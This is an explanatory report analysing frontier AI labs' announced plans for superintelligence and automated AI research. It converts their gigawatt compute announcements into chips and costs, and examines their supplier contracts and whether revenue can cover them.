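# Judging frontier AI labs' plans for superintelligence: compute, deployment, safety and public oversight

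## What frontier labs have said they will build

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Labs train a model by adjusting it a huge number of times on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The largest data centres for these chips draw as much electricity as a big city. Several labs now say they intend to build superintelligence or AI that does AI research, and they have announced computing capacity to match.

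Frontier labs' announcements mix statements that carry very different levels of commitment. A single press release can include a hope for the next decade, a date for a new system and a lease on a site that has no chips yet. Regulators, directors, investors and citizens need to distinguish these before they can judge a lab's plan, which requires a few definitions.

### Terms, and how the labs vary them

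Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans across most important intellectual tasks, but companies word it differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that it could be less than a decade away. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that he meant a single system smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions. This standard is lower, because a system could meet it without outperforming the best humans or covering most important tasks. A company could therefore truthfully announce superintelligence on Pachocki's definition well before reaching it on the usual one. Labs also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older term for AI that roughly matches people at most of these tasks, and of "transformative AI", which refers more to effects on society than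 to a level of skill.

The US government now uses the term differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Goel reported in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*. The order binds only the executive branch and does not change statutes, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition. A federal notice about "SI" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. On the same day, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety commitment. Signing it is not evidence that a company is building superintelligence, because the accord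 covers frontier models in general and one of the six leaders runs Nvidia, which sells chips.

An automated AI researcher is a system that chooses research questions and carries out AI research projects with little human direction. In 2025, Pachocki described it as a system that autonomously delivers on larger research projects, without mentioning that it would choose the questions.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) broadly means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". Anthropic also says there that it is delegating more and more of its development work to AI, so RSI has begun under the broader definition but not under Anthropic's.

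"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. Labs use it to make models (training), run them (inference) and experiment with ways to make better ones (research). The same chips can often do all three. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Readers therefore can't tell from an announced total how much compute will go towards a more capable system. The three uses also overlap more as AI takes on research, because an AI agent that runs an experiment is doing inference and research at once.

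Labs state the size of their plans in gigawatts of electric power that their data centres can draw. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, enough to power roughly 750,000 American homes at once, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Power is only an indirect measure of computing capacity. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt should support more computing in 2028 than in 2025. Analysts account for this by converting to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

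Gigawatt figures also differ in what they measure. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, reports "nameplate compute draw", the number of GPUs it has installed multiplied by the power each one draws, as Heffernan notes in *SpaceX*, citing the company's quarterly filing. The research group Epoch AI counts the power of the computing equipment in a building. OpenAI's figure of 10 gigawatts in Ohio refers to new energy infrastructure for a whole site, including cooling. Comparing two labs' figures without checking what each one includes can be quite misleading.

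### What each company has announced

OpenAI has published the most specific dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's internal goals were to have an automated research intern, using hundreds of thousands of GPUs, by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail. By June 2026 OpenAI had kept the date of the second goal but softened its wording. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says that by March 2028 AI systems, working alongside the company's staff, "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. Outsiders could in principle check whether a system runs research projects by itself, but the newer goal is worded so loosely that it would be hard to miss.

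In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its intern goal and returned to its firmer wording, again giving March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also stressed that people still set its research priorities, which is the part of the job a full automated researcher would take over.

OpenAI also went from describing the scale as a commitment to describing it as a plan, though the figure stayed the same. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had "committed" to about 30 gigawatts, at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion over the years. According to a spring 2026 memo, which Tangermann describes in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, the company planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

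The spending projection has changed more. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that the projection rose to $750 billion in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion. The earlier $1.4 trillion figure covered the cost of owning the equipment over its life and had no 2030 cut-off, so Tangermann's reading of the change to $600 billion as a cut of more than half is doubtful. Stan similarly cautions that the July figure includes "infrastructure", which the February one may have left out.

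Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a sale of shares, that it plans to "close the loop" by having its models take over the work of building their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in the newsletter thezvi, calls this the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. An aim in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in an interview, since US securities law makes the company answerable for misleading statements in a prospectus. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. This is a forecast about the world, not a commitment by the company.

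Anthropic has agreements with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX for a combined ten-plus gigawatts, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. The investment firm InterCapital itemises up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic's lease of a SpaceX site in Memphis adds a little over 0.3 gigawatts. These total at most about 8.8 gigawatts, so the rest of the ten must come from capacity not included in these figures. The prospectus does not state Anthropic's current capacity in gigawatts. The figure in circulation, 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, boasted of its lead.

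The remaining companies' goals come from their leaders' letters, speeches and posts. Some of these are more than a year old, so anyone relying on them should look for later ones. Most of the capacity figures are for single sites. Heffernan, writing for a trading-news website, took several of them second-hand from Epoch AI's database, so they need checking against the original. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Alibaba represents the Chinese labs in the table.

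| Company | Stated goal | Date | Scale | Source for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher; a "personal AGI" for everyone | March 2028 for the researcher | 30 GW by 2030 | Tangermann |
| Anthropic | "Close the loop" | None for itself; expects transformative AI by 2028 | Agreements for ten-plus GW | Wealth Professional |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk, July 2025: computing equal to 50 million H100 chips | Within five years | 1.4 GW installed at 30 June 2026; a path to 10 GW around Memphis | Heffernan |
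| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025: "personal superintelligence" for everyone | None | Louisiana site: 1.6 GW live, 5 GW planned | Heffernan |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, 2025: AGI | Five to ten years | About 110,000 GPUs rented from SpaceX from October 2026, besides Google's own data centres | Heffernan |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, November 2025: "humanist superintelligence" | None | Wisconsin site: 2.3 GW by May 2028 | Heffernan |
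| Safe Superintelligence | Founders, June 2024: safe superintelligence as the only product | None | Partnership with Nvidia, July 2026 | FutureSearch |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, September 2025: artificial superintelligence | None | Data-centre energy use in 2032 ten times that of 2022 | Wu's speech |

Only OpenAI names a month for reaching a particular capability. Musk's date is for a quantity of chips. Alibaba gives a multiple of its 2022 figure, so converting its plan to gigawatts requires knowing that figure.

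### Sorting the claims

Every claim in a lab's plan describes an aspiration, a dated target, a signed contract or operating capacity. An aspiration is something the lab would like, with either no date or no way to tell on the date whether it has happened. A dated target states what the lab will do and by when, but the only penalty for missing it is embarrassment. A signed contract commits a named supplier to deliver and usually commits the lab to pay, so the questions to ask are when the first delivery is due and which party can withdraw. Operating capacity is chips drawing power today, and the questions to ask are who counted them, when, and whose work they are doing.

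Claims about intelligence can never be classed as contracts, because no supplier will commit to delivering an automated researcher by March 2028 the way one will commit to supplying electricity or buildings. In most of these plans, the binding obligations therefore cover gigawatts of capacity, while the superintelligence meant to justify them remains a target or a hope.

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would like to build a "factory" able to add a gigawatt of capacity every week. That would mean 52 gigawatts a year, more than the whole of the 2030 plan. He presented this as an aspiration and said it would need more confidence in future models and revenue.

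OpenAI's target is 30 gigawatts by 2030. Converge Digest described an OpenAI graphic that shows available compute roughly tripling each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to an estimated 1.9 in 2025. To reach 30 by 2030, OpenAI's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is a slower rate than before, but it would require adding an average of 5.6 gigawatts a year, up from less than one.

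In the contract class, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. "Securing" is ambiguous, but *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) said it meant signing contracts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of compute capacity, which a hurried reader would take to mean running machines, though most were not running. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a report by 鲍 and 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, said that a large part of the total, 6 gigawatts with the cloud company Oracle, was still mostly under development that September.

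Two later OpenAI deals also count as contracts. In November 2026 OpenAI took 457 megawatts of capacity for six years on chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). In August it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, announced at 10 gigawatts, that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should start in 2028 and that construction should run through 2032. The lease is a contract, but the 800 megawatts is a dated target within it, and no capacity was operating when the deal was announced.

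OpenAI estimates that it had 1.9 gigawatts of operating capacity in 2025, about a sixteenth of the figure most people took from its announcements. Its capacity is almost certainly higher now.

### Adding figures that do not add

The most common mistake is to add up claims from different classes. For example, a journalist might add the figures from OpenAI's headlines, which are 1.9 gigawatts running, 10 secured in the United States, 10 in Ohio, and 10 of Nvidia systems that OpenAI said it would deploy under a partnership the two companies announced. The total of 31.9 gigawatts would seem to prove that OpenAI has already secured its 30-gigawatt target.

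The Nvidia and Ohio figures can't simply be added together, because the first counts chips and the second counts a site that will house them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the Ohio lease as infrastructure "for Nvidia compute". Some of the capacity already running is probably at OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, which is also included in the ten gigawatts secured. Without these overlaps, about 20 gigawatts of identifiable contracts remain, if the Ohio lease was additional to April's total. Part of the Ohio capacity will arrive after 2030. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI rejected an expansion in Texas, paused a project in Britain and abandoned one in Norway. At least ten gigawatts of the target must therefore come from deals that these headlines do not cover or that nobody has signed yet.

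The same double counting occurs between companies. SpaceX's 1.4 gigawatts includes more than 300 megawatts at its Memphis site, all of which it rents to Anthropic. Adding SpaceX's capacity to Anthropic's therefore counts those chips twice. The chips that Google rents have raised the same problem since October 2026.

Even a total based only on contracts can mislead, because contracts differ in who can end them. Press tallies of Anthropic's obligations, all based on the same prospectus, range from about $450 billion to $807 billion, the figure Muppidi and Hirsch give in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The larger total includes both the SpaceX lease, which can end on 90 days' notice from 2027, and an Amazon deal that lasts until 2036.

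### Why more computing should lead to superintelligence

All this construction rests on the belief that AI becomes more intelligent as it runs on larger computers, and that with enough computing power it will surpass human ability. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this belief from inside a lab.

Pachocki says that around 2017, OpenAI's researchers found that more compute consistently improved results in several unrelated projects: systems that learned games by playing against themselves, robotics, and language models that were forerunners of the GPT series. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned to use and narrowed its research to a few methods that could make use of it.

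Pachocki argues that even new algorithms are largely "discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers find them by running experiments and the labs with the most compute can run the most. One such discovery came in 2023, when OpenAI found a second way to use compute by scaling up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering.

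Under recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI does AI research, more compute would provide more research labour as well as bigger models. Pachocki calls this "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute" and expects AI to improve the chips and systems it runs on too. Pachocki cites internal results for a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI.

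The historical part of this is well supported. Anthropic, a competitor with no reason to flatter OpenAI, writes in *2028* that most gains in AI capability have come from using more compute, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but don't replace it. The claim about ideas is weaker. Compute and algorithmic progress go together, but labs with good ideas also attract the money for chips, so the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Sutskever, whose work helped start the scaling era, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that another age of research was beginning. Models have improved very quickly since then, which is evidence against the idea that scaling had stalled, but not against the view that new ideas caused much of the improvement.

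The last step, into RSI, depends on results that OpenAI has not published, and past scaling does not show that it will work. Pachocki also concedes that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to measure. Choosing a good research question is among the hardest skills to measure, so more compute could produce systems that far surpass people at mathematics and programming but still need people to tell them what to work on. Pachocki replies that AI need not exceed every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous. That is right, and it is a reason to take the plans seriously, but it does not show that they end in superintelligence as usually defined.

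China offers a rough test of the scaling argument. In *2028* Anthropic estimates that the best American systems lead the best Chinese ones by at least several months, and cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. If compute decided everything, a gap that large should produce a longer lead. Anthropic explains this by saying that Chinese labs have talented staff, get round export controls and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. If so, following takes much less compute than leading, and the small lead is consistent with the scaling argument. The explanation may be right, but it also suits the paper's purpose, which is to argue for tighter export controls.

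OpenAI also makes a commercial version of the argument, which it calls a flywheel. More compute makes better models, better models bring more use, and the revenue pays for more compute. This works only if customers keep paying, whereas Pachocki's loop depends on research results and could in principle run without customers. A lab that relies on the commercial loop needs most of its chips for inference, while one that relies on Pachocki's needs them for research, so a director or investor should ask which loop the plan depends on.

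### Why the labs say they must build it themselves

None of this explains why any particular company should do the building. Pachocki says OpenAI scaled up because that seemed the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world, and that it is now steering its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the same reason. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki add that making AI safe is a hard research problem, and that their researchers will need AI's help to solve it.

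Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect against other people's AI, which will be able to break into computer systems and perhaps help to engineer pathogens. In the same essay, Pachocki calls for slowdowns and does not conclude that the whole field should speed up.

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI because whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for them. It says the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act now. According to Mowshowitz's account of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that a lab that does not use AI to develop better AI will lose to one that does.

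In each of these arguments, the lab takes its rivals' progress as given, which may be accurate for any one lab. But OpenAI's plans are part of what Anthropic takes as given, and vice versa, so each lab's reasoning can be sound and still lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen. Pachocki comes close to saying this by distinguishing what OpenAI does to stay at the frontier from what the research community ought to do together.

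The arguments also don't establish how large the build-out needs to be. Influence over the technology requires being near the frontier, and defence requires models about as good as the attackers', but neither requirement leads to a figure of 30 gigawatts. In its memo, OpenAI compared its build-out with Anthropic's expected 7 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and described itself as "materially ahead and widening". A regulator or investor who accepts the case for staying at the frontier can still ask how large a lead that requires.

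## Converting gigawatts into chips and cost, and checking who pays

A gigawatt figure is of little use to regulators or investors until they convert it into a number of chips and a yearly cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a number for each step of the conversion, so anyone can repeat it when a lab announces a new site. Finding out who will pay is harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to pay their suppliers far more than they currently earn.

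### From power to chips

The first step is to check whether a gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Dividing a whole-site figure by the site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total power to computing power, gives the computing power. This ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1.7 in Epoch's model. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put the computing capacity of OpenAI's 10-gigawatt site in Ohio at up to roughly 8 gigawatts, which implies a ratio of about 1.25.

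The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. For the H100, Epoch starts with 1,275 watts per chip for the server and adds 14% for other equipment, which makes 1,453 watts. A gigawatt can therefore power about 688,000 H100s. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt can power only about 478,000.

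The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, the ratio of their rated speeds on 8-bit operations. A gigawatt of GB200s equals about 1.21 million H100-equivalents, 76% more than a gigawatt of H100s, even though it has fewer chips.

OpenAI had an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch's simplified mix has about three H100s or similar chips for every two Blackwells. The average chip in that mix draws about 1,710 watts and counts as 1.62 H100s, so 1.9 gigawatts gives 1.1 million chips, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's full model also allows for older chips, rounding and a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure covers whole sites. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

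OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more computing per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its power capacity grew about 9.5 times, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing power grew about 17 times. Anyone who uses a 2025 ratio to convert a 2030 power target into computing power will therefore get too low a figure.

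The method can also show when a target needs more power than its site would have. Musk's goal of computing power equal to 50 million H100s would take about 41 gigawatts with GB200s, and SpaceX has described a path to 10 gigawatts around Memphis. Chips would have to do about four times as much computing per watt as the GB200 to meet the goal with 10 gigawatts.

H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak specifications, which real workloads rarely reach, so it helps that Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing from its spending. Epoch took OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, worked out the rate of spending at the end of each year, and divided by the going price of an hour on a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000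 from spending and 384,000 from power.

### How much computing each lab has

Epoch's estimates for December 2025 cover the chips each lab uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
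| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX/xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI rents, but Epoch had to guess how many go to DeepMind and how many to cloud customers, advertising and other uses.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, so Epoch looked for other evidence. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was also renting many more chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is believable. Spending suggests a lower total, because Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that it had about 75% as much power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may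 have added capacity late in the year or paid less for computing.

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). The essay assumed that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running. The September estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million for the five labs, or 38% of that total. If chips take six months rather than three to go from sale to use, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share rises to about half.

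OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. This affects the labs' plans because a lab's computing can grow faster than the industry's only while the lab can still take share from other users. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

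### What a gigawatt costs

In October 2025, Altman put the cost of about 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. This is a lifetime cost, so comparing it with annual revenue requires converting it to a yearly figure.

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, when its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. At the midpoint of 1.25 gigawatts, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, and Epoch cites outside forecasts that it would end the year with 5 to 6 gigawatts, which implies about $13 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $47 billion pays for a gigawatt for about three and a half years. If Altman had a five-year life in mind, OpenAI was counting on a lower price than it was paying, perhaps because an owner doesn't pay a landlord's profit.

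Current contracts mostly give a similar lifetime price, though they bundle different things:

- OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter that keeps a ledger of such deals. 鲍 and 张 put OpenAI's capacity with Oracle at 6 gigawatts. If both figures cover the same capacity, the price is $50 billion per gigawatt.
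- Anthropic's five-year leases of Google-designed chips from Broadcom cost about $161.2 billion in rent. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* gives 3.5 gigawatts for the Broadcom deal. Dividing one by the other gives $46 billion per gigawatt for the chips alone, but Anthropic has not confirmed that the leases match that capacity.
- Nvidia is backing the first phase of the Ohio campus with up to $105 billion. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, gives that phase as 4.25 gigawatts. The resulting $25 billion per gigawatt is the limit of Nvidia's support, and the full cost may be much higher.

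These yearly prices also provide a check on OpenAI's latest forecast of $856 billion in compute and infrastructure spending from 2026 to 2030. If capacity rises in a straight line from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts, it averages about 16, and the forecast works out to nearly $11 billion per gigawatt per year. If capacity grows by the same percentage each year, most of it arrives late, so the average is lower and the figure rises to about $17 billion. OpenAI's recent price falls between these figures, so the spending forecast and the 30-gigawatt target are at least consistent with each other.

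OpenAI has not signed contracts for all of this. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, about half of the $1.4 trillion that Altman described as committed. That total excludes data-centre leases, such as the one in Ohio, and includes some contracts that run past 2030.

### Which contracts a lab can leave

Under a non-cancellable commitment, the lab pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. OpenAI is still private, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. Anthropic had to describe its terms when it sold shares to the public, so its filings are the best source on how such contracts work.

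Anthropic has promised minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and at least $47.2 billion to Microsoft by 2033. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach or, with Microsoft, if capacity doesn't arrive. The Broadcom leases are just as hard to leave. These four deals make up the $441.7 billion that AIStockWire marks as non-cancellable, about two-thirds of the Anthropic contracts on its ledger.

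Nscale, a cloud company with a contract worth up to $44.6 billion, bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its targets. Lambda, another supplier, has a $41.3 billion contract, but either side can end most of it if Lambda fails to secure its building in time.

The SpaceX deal looks larger than either, at up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe about $9 billion after giving notice. Because SpaceX can also leave and take the chips back, an analyst who treats the deal as a small liability should also treat its chips as insecure capacity.

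### Why the totals disagree

The early totals for Anthropic came from confidential drafts of its prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* repeats what Reuters found in one draft, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) repeats what The Wall Street Journal found in a later one. Later reports, including Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's coverage, drew on the public filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic had left its own total blank. Anthropic filled in the blank a week later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and raised the figure on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

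| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from an early draft; about 80% owed regardless of use |
| Over $600 billion | 20 October | Compute contracts in a later draft, with $150 billion more under negotiation |
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases from major partners, without chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | All deals named in the public filing, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
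| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, including deals signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The rise from $518 billion to over $600 billion came from a newer draft, while the later differences come more from what each total counts. The $807 billion includes an AMD deal with no fixed price and up to $150 billion for Google's chips, which is only Anthropic's estimate. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's own total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed dollar commitments. These are probably the same Google and AMD deals. Anthropic's total does include $451.2 billion for leases that had not begun by the end of September.

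The best single figure for what Anthropic must pay is $900.9 billion, although some of the leases depend on permits or financing and may never begin. Adding the deals without fixed prices brings the total to more than $1 trillion, which is closer to what Anthropic hopes to use.

### Whether revenue can cover the bill

A total spread over almost twenty years has to be converted to a yearly cost before it can be compared with one year's revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, less than half that cost, and had reached about $68 billion by the third quarter.

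The estimate depends heavily on the SpaceX contract, which accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion and is the one Anthropic can most easily leave. The other four contracts together average about $66 billion a year, roughly equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Paying for them alone would still leave nothing for staff, electricity at its own sites or any other supplier.

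Anthropic's payment schedule is a better test because it covers all the fixed commitments and shows when they fall due. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports payments of $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and about $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year. Compute took about 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To keep compute at that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its recent pace.

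Anthropic has the money for the next year or so. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to business partners. The total is roughly $237 billion, over three times the first year's commitments but only about half of those due by 2030. The $104 billion net loss that headlines quoted for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay, because about $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose when the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion.

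OpenAI's forecast leaves a much larger gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the company expects revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, compute and infrastructure spending of $856 billion, and other spending of $262 billion. Compute and infrastructure alone would exceed revenue, and investors or lenders would have to supply the missing $278 billion. Even that gap assumes that revenue grows from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, about 77% a year. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* adds that by 2028 OpenAI is on track to have used up the $122 billion it raised in March.

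### The optimists and the doubters

Optimists point out that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and notes that it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Revenue in the third quarter was also about twelve times that of a year earlier, which makes tripling revenue by 2028 look modest.

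The ratio has since fallen to about $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter, when compute cost $9.9 billion according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace the short-notice rentals as new sites open. That is plausible, but the ratio had risen partly because customers wanted more than Anthropic's chips could serve, so almost every chip was busy. Once suppliers deliver capacity ahead of demand, Anthropic will pay for idle chips under its long contracts and the ratio will drop. The company warns investors that margins may shrink for this reason.

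Doubters point first to Anthropic's customers. Kahn found that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future business with Anthropic, a little over 1% of what it has since promised its suppliers. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Mint adds that 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue came from customers violating Anthropic's terms of service, probably including rival labs that train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic would lose some of that revenue if it enforced the terms.

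The doubters have newer evidence from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months don't refute a forecast for 2030, but revenue growing by 77% a year would normally rise about 10% in that time.

There is a strong case that Anthropic can pay for the next year. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay through 2030 depends on growth that neither has under contract, and OpenAI would also need new investors.

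### Suppliers who are also lenders

Some of the money for these contracts comes from the companies that receive it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom will take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the whole amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Anthropic's suppliers Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD also bought shares in the $26 billion private sale.

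This arrangement lets a young company secure capacity that banks might not finance. It also makes a supplier's investment weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's, because part of the money returns to the supplier as sales. If a lab's revenue falls short, the supplier loses both a customer and an investment.

The companies building the data centres are already spending more cash, including capital spending, than they bring in. 鲍 and 张 put this shortfall, called negative free cash flow, at $23.7 billion for Oracle and $5.7 billion in one quarter for the cloud company CoreWeave. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed even Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Both have large businesses outside AI and can borrow cheaply, so they can sustain this longer than Oracle or CoreWeave.

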